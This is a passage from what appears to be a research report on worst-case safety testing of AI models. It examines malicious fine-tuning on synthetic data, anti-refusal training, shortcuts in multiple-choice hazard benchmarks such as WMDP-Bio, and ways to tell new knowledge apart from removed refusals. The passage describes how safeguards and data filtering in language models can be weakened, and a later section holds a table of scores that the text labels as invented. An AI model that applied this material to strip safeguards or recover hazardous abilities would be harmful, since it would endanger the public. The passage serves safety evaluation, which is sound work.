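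All the fine-tuning used ordinary PubMed text. Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions, and the largest DETER model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack. But they did not train the models on questions and answers, paraphrases or any other synthetic data, and nobody appears to have done so since. The *Deep Ignorance* study of filtered models also based its figure of 305 million tokens on raw text, so both sets of results measure resistance to only one kind of data.

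DETER's advantage could be larger or smaller than 20-fold with other training data. Glarou and Jaggi's threshold is based on how well a model predicts PubMed articles, and training on more of them is the most direct way to improve at that. A model trained on questions might need more tokens to reach the same threshold but learn to answer medical questions sooner. A model can also learn to predict a set of documents and remain poor at answering questions about them.

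A token count also combines two requirements, source text and computing power, that synthetic data separates. With ordinary documents, someone who needs 20 times as many tokens has to find more text or repeat what they have. With synthetic data, they can generate hundreds of times the length of the same few documents, so they are limited more by computing power and access to a suitable generator. A developer who reports resistance in tokens should therefore say what the tokens were, how much source material they came from and which ability had returned when the count stopped.

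## Wrong questions, answers and reasoning steps

A synthetic dataset's token count includes wrong items as well as right ones. Most of the errors are accidents that the evaluator doesn't know about, though OpenAI had o3 put errors into protocols on purpose and *Deep Ignorance* used deliberately false documents.

### Five kinds of error

The table gives an example of each kind of error, based on the bread passage, in which dough doubles in one hour at 26 °C and in about three hours at 16 °C.

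| Error | Example | Can a non-expert see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "What matters most for a light loaf?", with "temperature" as the only accepted answer | Only if the wording itself is unclear |
| Answer the document does not support | "Dough takes eight hours to double at 6 °C" | Yes, by comparing it with the document |
| Faithful copy of a mistaken document | The manual misprints the time at 16 °C as six hours, and the item repeats it | No |
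| Right answer with false reasoning | Three hours, because every five degrees of cooling add an hour | Sometimes |
| Missing condition | "Shape the dough after one hour", with no temperature | Only if the document states the condition |

A careful reader with the document and no training in the field can therefore catch many errors. It is harder for them to notice that an answer leaves out a condition the document takes for granted. The bread passage assumes ordinary baker's yeast. Sourdough would rise more slowly, but only someone who bakes would think to add that. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) separates errors of inclusion, such as a false statement, from errors of omission. Omissions are easy to miss because every word of the answer may come straight from the document.

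Noticing ambiguity often takes expertise too. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reports that specialists reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly. They blamed many of the near-universal failures on unclear phrasing, superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible answer. A reader can't spot that last problem without knowing the second answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) cites an earlier finding that crowdworkers disagreed with experts about question quality 25% of the time.

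Mistakes in the source document are the hardest to see. In *FLAWS* (2025), two models each inserted an error into the same 59 scientific papers. Reviewers judged 90% of one model's insertions and 97% of the other's to be real scientific errors, and found no surface inconsistencies in any of the papers. Anyone who checked a training item against such a paper would approve it even if it repeated the error. Imprecision can carry over from the source too. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) warns that questions generated from experts' statements of a medical review's objectives may be too vague or too specific because the statements were.

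Bad arithmetic is easy to spot, but a made-up rule such as the five-degree one is harder to catch, because its absence from the passage doesn't prove it false. Most worked reasoning includes steps that the document leaves out, and many of those are correct.

### Measured error rates

Careful pipelines can now write questions from textbooks with few errors. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write multiple-choice questions from chapters on machine learning and finance, and Claude Opus 4.6 check them. Experts then worked through a random tenth of the questions and found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance ones. For comparison, the paper cites error rates of 5% and 6.5% for two widely used human-curated benchmarks.

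The generator first built a solution as a chain of steps taken from the chapter, then wrote a question that the chain answered. This order probably helped, because the checker could go through the steps one by one instead of solving the problem from scratch. Still, finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the whole set has none. An expert who finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen items can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%.

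Two other expert reviews found defect rates of a few percent, although they counted different things. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, reviewers of an emergency medicine exam found factual errors in 6% of the AI-written questions and 4% of the human-written ones. More of the AI-written questions were also at the wrong level of difficulty (14% against 1%). Doctoral students reviewed problems from *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and reported defects that could mislead or block a specialist in 5 of the 138 reviews.

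Laboratory papers may be harder for models than any of this material, because a textbook author has already sorted and explained the facts, and other books repeat them. Evidence on how well models read research papers is less encouraging. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo eight questions about articles on microphysics in weather models, and its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98% depending on the question. GPT-4 Turbo is old, and newer models should do better.

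Error rates rise sharply when a model picks its own sources. The same paper cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support even when it could search the web. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a judge model rated 4,649 real citations that three open-weight models had given for biomedical claims. It found that 37% supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share pointing to the wrong paper at about 11%, and both judges read only titles and abstracts. A generator given the right document has an easier task, but these figures are a reason to distrust any "supporting" reference it adds from memory.

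The share of questions that a filter removes is a poor estimate of how many were wrong. *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (2025) reports that a pipeline wrote 173,318 questions from papers on radiation and cancer biology and kept 16,680, or just under 10%. An automatic judge scored the rest too low, but many may have been correct and only dull or badly worded. Questions with wrong answers can also pass a filter, because it may check for other qualities. The filter in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) scores biology questions for relevance, clarity and closeness to a paper's main finding.

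Specialists make mistakes too, especially in difficult questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected very hard questions from subject-matter experts. FutureHouse later audited the biology and chemistry questions, using human reviewers and AI analysis of the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

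The search for hard questions may have made this worse. If organisers look for questions that leading models fail, they can easily pick ones with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. They accepted 668 as written, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some corrections concerned only notation or the worked reasoning, so not all of the questions that were corrected or left unsettled had wrong answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass at first, more than 92% of the question texts were sound, but 38% of the answers and 66% of the worked reasoning were wrong. They classify errors into ten types for reasoning, five for questions and four for answers.

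Ordinary exams seem to have far fewer errors. In *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, only 0.6% of human-written items needed correction, mostly because they had several right answers or a wrong answer marked as correct, though that figure excludes errors nobody noticed. The range from 0.6% to 29% for human authors still suggests that difficulty and checking matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the question. Questions from specialised papers in a hazardous field are likely to be difficult, and few people are available to check them.

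### Checking by a second model

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 items and 8% of them are wrong. A second model checks them all, catching 80% of the wrong items but also rejecting 5% of the correct ones. The second column of results assumes that the checker shares many of the generator's mistakes and catches only 30% of the wrong items.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items removed | 640 | 240 |
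| Wrong items left | 160 | 560 |
| Good items removed | 460 | 460 |
| Total items left | 8,900 | 9,300 |
| Share of remaining items that are wrong | 1.8% | 6.0% |

In general, if a share $e$ of the items is wrong, and the checker catches a share $c$ of those and rejects a share $f$ of the good ones, the share still wrong is

$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

When $c$ equals $f$, the checker is rejecting items at random and the error rate stays the same.

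Misreadings that both models make can easily produce the lower figure. If they account for 500 of the 800 errors, and the checker catches none of those but 80% of the other 300, it removes 240 errors, or 30% of the total. A second independent checker as good as the one in the first column would reduce the error rate from 1.8% to about 0.4%. Running the first checker again would help much less, because it would probably miss the same items.

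Models from different companies may also have blind spots in common. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models that reviewed papers on microbes and cancer tended to name the same limitations, while experts named different and complementary ones. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, experts flagged mismatched answer options in 8 of 85 questions, but Claude, Gemini and Llama rarely did. Neither study measured how often a checker misses a generator's factual errors, so the 30% figure is illustrative. An evaluator could measure the real rate by having experts label a few hundred items and comparing their labels with the checker's.

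Correct items that a checker rejects also matter. In the 30% case, 460 of the 700 rejected items were correct. If the checker tends to reject what it can't follow, the correct items lost will mostly be difficult and obscure ones, much as selective refusals remove sensitive ones.

### Documents, agreement and experts

Checking against the source document is the easiest way to find unsupported answers and dropped conditions. The checker needs to read only one passage, and a person without specialist training can do the job. But this check won't catch errors copied faithfully from the document, and it can't show whether a reasoning step that goes beyond the document is true.

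To check agreement among answers, the evaluator has several models answer each question without seeing the proposed answer, then looks for items on which they disagree with the key or with each other. If the models work without the document, this can expose a misprint, since a model that knows about bread may answer three hours where the manual has six. It can also expose ambiguous questions. However, models will often disagree about an obscure fact because they don't know it. An evaluator who deletes every disputed item would keep mainly facts that models already know, which add little to a worst-case test.

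Disagreement is more useful for deciding which questions an expert should check. Islam and colleagues had their experts examine a second sample of questions that at least one of two strong models had answered incorrectly, because they reasoned that strong models often "fail" a question because its key is wrong. Similarly, the study of preclinical exams found that a low share of correct answers from students was the most consistent sign of a flawed question, though cut-offs based on such statistics missed a notable proportion of flawed questions.

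Experts can find every kind of error, but they are slow. Islam and colleagues' experts needed about 24 minutes per question, so checking 10,000 items would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A random sample of 400 would take 160 hours. The expert should find about seven errors in it if 1.8% of the items were wrong, and about 24 if 6% were wrong. That difference is large enough to tell fairly clearly which column of the table applies. With a sample of 50, the expected counts would be about one and three, which are too close to tell apart.

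Checking a random sample measures the error rate but doesn't correct the other 9,600 items. It can still lead to corrections if the errors have a common cause, such as one badly scanned manual or a generator that often omits temperatures. Expert judgement also has limits. Zhai and colleagues used independent expert teams and several leading models, and still left more than a quarter of the exam unresolved.

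### How much errors harm the trained model

In mathematics, models can learn a lot from reasoning that reaches the wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long worked solutions written by another model. They repeated the training with damaged versions of the solutions, or with the same number of solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

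| Solutions used for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct, with every digit replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Training on wrong answers lowered the score by about three points, while shuffling the reasoning steps removed the whole gain from training. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned the structure of long reasoning, in which a solver tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. The three-point drop is uncertain because most of it comes from a contest with only 30 problems, of which the model trained on wrong answers solved 9 and the model trained on correct ones solved 12.

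Filtering out doubtful answers did not help in a larger study either. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, filtered them in various ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of those that remained. The model averaged 41.6 across mathematics, coding and science tests with randomly chosen answers, and 40.0 with answers verified by GPT. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. For coding and science questions too, no filter clearly beat keeping every answer. One possible reason is that verification removes difficult problems, which the generator gets wrong most often and which may teach the most.

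Both studies used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and the models had probably learned most of the mathematics beforehand. A wrong sum in one solution is unlikely to change what a model has learned about addition from millions of other examples. Errors do more harm in reward training, where Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys removed most of the benefit. They may also do more harm in items that teach facts. If the only items about dough at 16 °C wrongly give six hours, the model has nothing to correct them with.

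The best recent evidence on factual answers comes from *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), which describes Token Inoculation, a safeguard for closed models that teaches a model to refuse hazardous biology questions unless the provider adds a special marker. In one experiment, Lee, Han and Yun varied the share of correct answers among the training questions from 30% to 100%, assigning the levels at random. With more correct answers, the model retained more accuracy on a test of hazardous biology when the marker was present. The rest of the data stayed the same, so the wrong answers must have caused the loss of accuracy.

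The experiment is less informative about teaching new facts. The original model already scored 79.2% on that test, and the main version of the trained model scored 80.4% with the marker, so correct answers mostly preserved existing knowledge. The training questions in the main experiment were also multiple-choice. If they had four options, as the test questions did, 30% correct is barely better than the 25% expected from random guessing. An evaluator whose data is 2% or 6% wrong should expect a much smaller effect.

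Training on correct answers can also make a model less accurate if the facts are new to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a Google model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. A model trained only on unfamiliar facts scored 37.5% on the test questions if training stopped early and 25.8% if training continued until it had memorised all the facts.

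Stopping training early avoids most of this harm, but it also leaves most of the new facts unlearned, which is a serious drawback in a worst-case test. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) largely avoided both problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts cut a small model's accuracy on facts it already knew by about 15 points. When they also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier outputs, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

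Kaplan and colleagues traced the forgetting to similarity between new and old facts. Training on facts about invented places with realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, while labelling the invented places with random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Forgetting may therefore be worse in specialised fields, where many strains, compounds or software versions have similar names. In such a field, a test that used ordinary fine-tuning could understate the capability a more skilled attacker would get from the same data, even if every item were correct.

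The effect of wrong items probably also depends on how they are spread across facts. The 160 wrong items left by the better checker could come from 160 different facts, each wrong in one of its five wordings, so the model would still train on four correct versions of each. Or they could come from 32 facts that are wrong in all five wordings because the generator copied them from mistaken documents. The error rate is 1.8% in both cases, but in the second the model has no correct version to learn from.

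### Why procedures suffer more than quizzes

A model that answers each question in a quiz correctly 95% of the time will average 19 out of 20. If the same model has to give 20 steps of a procedure, and the procedure fails if any step is wrong, the chance of complete success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Raising reliability from 90% to 99% per step increases the chance of success from 12% to 82%. The quiz score would rise only from 90% to 99%.

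The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is essential and that nobody notices a mistake. Real procedures are often more tolerant. A slightly wrong amount of salt doesn't ruin a loaf, and a baker who sees that the dough hasn't risen can wait. If the user corrected half of the wrong steps, the 36% would rise to 60%. Errors may also cluster, with a model getting some procedures entirely right and others badly wrong, which would raise the share that succeed completely.

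The same arithmetic applies to the two checkers. As a rough upper estimate of the harm, suppose the target model knew nothing about a field beforehand and reproduced errors at the rate they occurred in its training data. It would get all 20 steps right about 70% of the time if 1.8% of the training items were wrong, and about 29% of the time if 6% were wrong. On a quiz of separate questions, the two models would score 98% and 94%, a difference that a benchmark of 100 questions could easily miss.

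## Narrow style and misleading benchmark gains

Narrow style is sameness of wording, length, difficulty and answer format in data from one generator. It can make a test result misleading even when the training set contains no errors. A generator prompted for questions about the bread passage might begin most of them with "A baker notices that", require one inference each time, and answer in three sentences. In its multiple-choice items, the correct option may tend to be the longest because it includes the temperature or some other condition.

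Narrow style can distort a result in either direction. A target model that learns to pick the longest option will score higher on any test where the correct answer tends to be the longest, without knowing more about bread. But if bakers describe their problems in their own words, the same model may do worse than it would have after more varied training.

### Whether mixing generators helps

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text. Shuffling the words hardly affected the result, which means that much of a model's style lies in its choice of words. The classifier performed well above chance even on summaries of the texts. But it could barely distinguish texts that one model had written under different sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. Raising the randomness will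 therefore give an evaluator more variants in much the same style.

Paraphrasing removes only part of a model's style. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) altered surface features of model-written texts and paraphrased them, which made the source model harder to identify but left a substantial signal. They could even tell apart lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model. If one model rewords training items written by another, some of the original model's style will probably remain.

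Another option is to use several generators. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested this with a public collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks that people had answered. The researchers made one version in which a Llama model wrote all the answers and another in which four models from different developers each wrote some of them. They fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the human answers. The models' answers were on average about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in wording.

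Schaffelder and Gatt measured style mainly by perplexity, which is $e^{L/T}$ for a text of $T$ tokens with a total next-token loss of $L$. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens, averaged over the text. For the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, the median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other small models' answers and 7.04 on human answers.

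The original model's average perplexity on text written by the fine-tuned versions was 1.26 after training on one generator's answers, 1.38 after training on four generators' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Mixing generators widened the style but closed only about 8% of the gap between single-source and human data. In the most favourable comparison, where the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on answers from very large generators, it closed about 20%. Models trained on mixed sources also predicted human-written text better than those trained on a single source.

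This is modest evidence for mixing generators in a worst-case test. The single source and the target were always Llama models, so the single-source versions were trained on output from a closely related model or from the same model. An evaluator would more often use a stronger model from another family. Schaffelder and Gatt also acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of diversity from other differences between the generators. They did not test whether the trained models had learned any facts. Still, mixing takes little extra effort, and it also helps when generators refuse different requests.

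### Anthropic's synthetic test documents

Synthetic documents can also mislead when researchers use them to test a tool. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers needed a classifier to find the harmful documents but had no labelled examples for comparing candidates, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A helpful-only version of the model wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public test of knowledge related to such weapons and to cyberattacks.

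The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that Anthropic had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining collection, so the team used the small model for the main scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

The second filtering step did not help. Models pretrained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on hazardous questions, when they should have done worse. With the small classifier alone, accuracy on those questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (random guessing gives 25%).

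Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm may be hard to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the gap between 0.96 and 0.94 was small. The test may also have been too easy. Sonnet was judging text from versions of itself, and the harmful and harmless documents came from different versions answering different sets of questions. A classifier might have picked up on those differences as well as the harmful content.

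The same mismatch can affect training data. A generator usually answers a question with a tidy text about one subject. A person with a failed loaf may describe the oven, the flour and the weather before mentioning that the kitchen was cold. A target model could do well on thousands of tidy items and still miss the cause in an account like this. If one generator wrote both the training items and the test, the evaluator would see the high score but not this weakness.

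### Guessing answers without the question

Multiple-choice tests also have weaknesses. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, has 1,273 four-option questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% on WMDP-Bio for four models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a range of 58.6% to 78.2% on the chemistry part, but cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability.

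A model can get a good part of its score on a multiple-choice benchmark without knowing the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Three models that were given the options without the questions scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, compared with about 179 expected if their successes were independent, so the options in many questions must contain clues that different models can use.

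O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch, with or without filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | All 1,273 questions | 405 set aside | 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
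| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stronger filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The filtered models were trained on little text about the subject but still answered about half of the guessable questions correctly. Reporting only the overall score would overstate their knowledge of the subject.

However, a model that can answer without the question may be using real knowledge. If one option is that yeast works more slowly in the cold and the other three are false statements about yeast, a baker can choose correctly without reading the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options. Some of it relied on shallow clues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When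 a model guessed the question on a school science test and chose the correct option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time.

The results in the table suggest that knowledge also helped on the 405 discarded questions. The unfiltered model led the weakly filtered one by 16.5 points on those questions and by 9.3 points on the ones O'Brien and colleagues kept. Discarding guessable questions therefore removes some evidence of knowledge as well as the shortcuts, and an evaluator would do better to report scores on both sets.

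The remaining 868 questions probably still contain shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues made another version of the test, with 1,076 questions, in which the options never appear together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored between 24% and 27% on this version, about the same as guessing, but about 34% to 35% on the 868 questions, where the options appear together. The two versions use different selections of questions, but part of this gap probably arises because the models can compare the options when they appear together.

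Training can make shortcuts much more effective. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test built from human exams, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU that a model had written entirely from documents. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for a total of ten, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. Model-written options therefore seem easier to tell apart than human-written ones, which matters for evaluators who generate multiple-choice items.

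Removing the questions that an untrained model can guess may not be enough. Chandak and colleagues also tested GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Prompting a model with only the answer options works less well on GoldenSwag than on the original, but after training on the options, their model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. This is a concern for worst-case tests because the target model always gets some training. However, a high score without the question shows only that shortcuts exist, and a model that also sees the question may not use them.

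Developers can check generated items for clues to the correct answer before training on them. *SALUTE* (2026) describes using a judge model to mark down items whose options give the answer away through length, specificity or copied wording. A judge that reads one item at a time could miss a pattern across thousands of them, such as correct options that are on average three words longer than wrong ones. Training a small model on the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues did, is a better way to find such patterns.

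### False documents that raised scores

Scores can also rise after training on documents that are deliberately wrong. In their main fine-tuning attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 24,453 raw biology papers, going through them twice for a total of 305 million tokens. This training gave the models no practice with multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make filtered models more resistant to this kind of attack by teaching them false biology.

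Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. O'Brien and colleagues mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining. The false documents slightly slowed later learning from the real papers, as measured by multiple-choice questions. But they gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

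O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. They also suspect that the false claims never formed a coherent set of beliefs, because Claude had rewritten each document separately. If the documents were baking manuals, one might state that dough doubles faster in the cold, and another that it doesn't rise at all.

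This explanation fits the evidence about shortcuts, but the researchers did not test it directly. Some true statements may have survived the rewriting, especially in the subtler version, and the added school biology may have been correct, so the models could have learned some real biology from either. Training another copy on the same amount of accurate, harmless cell biology would have helped settle this. If its score had risen as much, general familiarity with the field would have been enough to explain the result.

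### Separating four causes of a gain

A target model may score higher after malicious fine-tuning because it refuses fewer questions, has become familiar with the test's format, has become better at using knowledge it already had, or has learned something new. A single score before and after training combines these effects, so an evaluator needs several comparisons to tell them apart.

The evaluator measures the effect of refusals by giving one copy of the model only anti-refusal training. The effect depends heavily on the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP-Bio questions, so removing refusals could add at most 0.6 points. On OpenAI's written biology test, removing refusals accounted for most of the same model's gain.

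Schaffelder and Gatt found that even fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers weakened their models' safeguards, whether people or models had written the answers. Models trained on synthetic answers also tended to write better responses to harmful requests than those trained on human answers. The remaining comparisons should therefore start from the copy that already complies. Otherwise, an evaluator who trains the released model on harmless questions may attribute a gain to familiarity with the format when it came from fewer refusals.

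To measure familiarity with the format, the evaluator trains the compliant copy on harmless items that look like the hazardous ones, such as multiple-choice questions about cheesemaking. The evaluator produces the same number of items, using the same generator and instructions. Using the same generator lets the copy learn its patterns, such as making the correct option longest, without learning anything about the hazardous field.

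O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar comparison with about 99,000 training examples from MMLU, after filtering out hazardous biology. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and a filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. They concluded that unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's low score. That is plausible, since both models had seen millions of practice tasks in the last stage of pretraining. But Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the MMLU training examples are mostly reading comprehension. Practice with questions more like WMDP-Bio's might have had a larger effect.

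Wang and Heckel found a much larger effect in mathematics. According to published results, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the original. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same kind of practice before testing it, using reinforcement learning first on one solved problem and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts had reached. After this practice, the average gap almost disappeared.

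One model, which had been trained on a stronger model's output, kept its lead. Training on a strong generator's worked reasoning may therefore add something that practice alone does not. Wang and Heckel's procedure probably also helps a model use the mathematics it already knows, so it does not isolate the effect of format. They also tried supervised training on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and one model's accuracy on the same benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Training on a single harmless dataset therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much familiarity with the format raises scores.

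Testing a model on facts left out of its training helps distinguish what it already knew from what the training taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test whether unlearning methods delete knowledge from a model. They divided facts into two groups that gave no clues about each other. After unlearning, they trained the model on questions about one group and tested it on the other. If accuracy on the untrained group recovered, the model must still have contained those facts. For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training.

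They also checked that the training could not teach the held-out facts by accident, using random birth years for invented people, which the model had never seen. After training on some of these people, its best accuracy on the others was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

In a worst-case test, the evaluator would divide the facts in the source documents at random and generate training items for only half of them. All the wordings of a fact have to stay in the same half. Suppose that training on field items raises the score by $\Delta_h$ points on the held-out facts and by $\Delta_c$ on the covered ones, compared with the model that has practised on harmless items. The gain from old knowledge is then roughly $\Delta_h$, and the gain from new knowledge is roughly

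$$\Delta_c - \Delta_h$$

This estimate can be too high or too low. It can be too high because a training item may remind the model of a fact it had stored but could not recall, which would count as new knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues also found that learning new facts can make a model forget others, and a lower score on the held-out facts would increase the difference. The estimate can be too low when facts in the two halves are related. A model that learns how long dough takes at 16 °C can make a better guess about 18 °C, so some new knowledge would count as old.

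The method also works poorly for skills. Someone who practises diagnosing dense loaves may get better at diagnosing flat ones, and no way of splitting the items can prevent that. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions and overlapping facts from WMDP before using it. A gain on held-out troubleshooting items could mean that the model has learned a new skill, which a worst-case test is meant to detect.

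Open-ended questions, or questions written by experts who have not seen the training data, can show whether a gain holds outside the generator's format. The questions in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench are both open-ended and written by such experts. Grading is harder without answer options, but Chandak and colleagues found that a model can do it well if it has a reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, even a grader with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with an exact checking program (0.97, where 1 is full agreement). Agreement was only 0.26 for multiple-choice results, mostly because they gave the tested model credit for problems it could not solve without options.

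The grader should preferably not be the generator or a closely related model. In Schaffelder and Gatt's tests, Llama models preferred their own summaries to those written by other models and people. A target model that has learned the generator's style might benefit from the same preference, although giving the grader a reference answer should reduce the problem.

### An invented set of scores

Suppose an evaluator runs all these comparisons. The numbers below are invented percentages of correct answers. Each row after the first adds one kind of training to the row above. The last column uses open-ended questions from experts about the same facts as the field items.

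| Model | Held-out facts, multiple choice | Covered facts, multiple choice | Covered facts, expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| + refusal-only training | 48 | 48 | 28 |
| + harmless items, same format | 55 | 55 | 29 |
| + synthetic items from the field | 60 | 72 | 39 |

The multiple-choice score on the covered facts rises by 32 points, of which 8 come from fewer refusals, 7 from familiarity with the format, and 17 from the field items. The field items also raise the score on the held-out facts by 5 points, which suggests that about 5 of the 17 points come from knowledge the model already had and about 12 from new knowledge.

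The gain from the field items looks smaller on the expert questions. If the model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, multiple-choice scores of 55% and 72% mean that it knows 40% and about 63% of the answers. That would be a gain of 23 points in knowledge, but the score on the expert questions rises by only 10. The model may have learned to recognise answers that it cannot produce, or it may still be using clues in the options. The harmless items would not reveal clues that exist only in the hazardous field, such as a technical term that appears mainly in correct answers.

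If the last row were 67, 67 and 29, the field items would still raise the multiple-choice score by 12 points, but equally on covered and held-out facts, and the score on the expert questions would not rise. The evaluator would then have little reason to think that the synthetic data had taught the model anything about the field. If instead the score on held-out facts stayed at 55 while the score on covered facts rose to 72 and the score on expert questions to 50, that would be good evidence of new knowledge.

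The order of the runs can also affect the results. If the model refuses some questions because it does not recognise the format as a test, practice with harmless items might also reduce refusals. The evaluator would then attribute a larger gain to training against refusals if it came first than if it came second. With enough computing power, the evaluator could run both orders and report the range.

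Small tests cannot support such a fine breakdown. If an evaluator split the 868 WMDP-Bio questions in half, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 50% on 434 questions would be about 3.4 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be chance. Comparing results question by question and repeating runs would help. In OpenAI's gpt-oss results, a refusal-only run isolates the first cause, but the small gains from the extra biology data combine the other three.

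## What the results say about real attackers

Even if a gain holds up in all these comparisons, it was measured on a model that an evaluator trained, so applying the result to attackers requires a further argument. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to understand the "ceiling for adversarial misuse". If a test does find a level that no attacker could exceed, a low score is reassuring whoever the attackers are.

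### The ceiling argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The evaluator's training data is at least as good as any attacker's.
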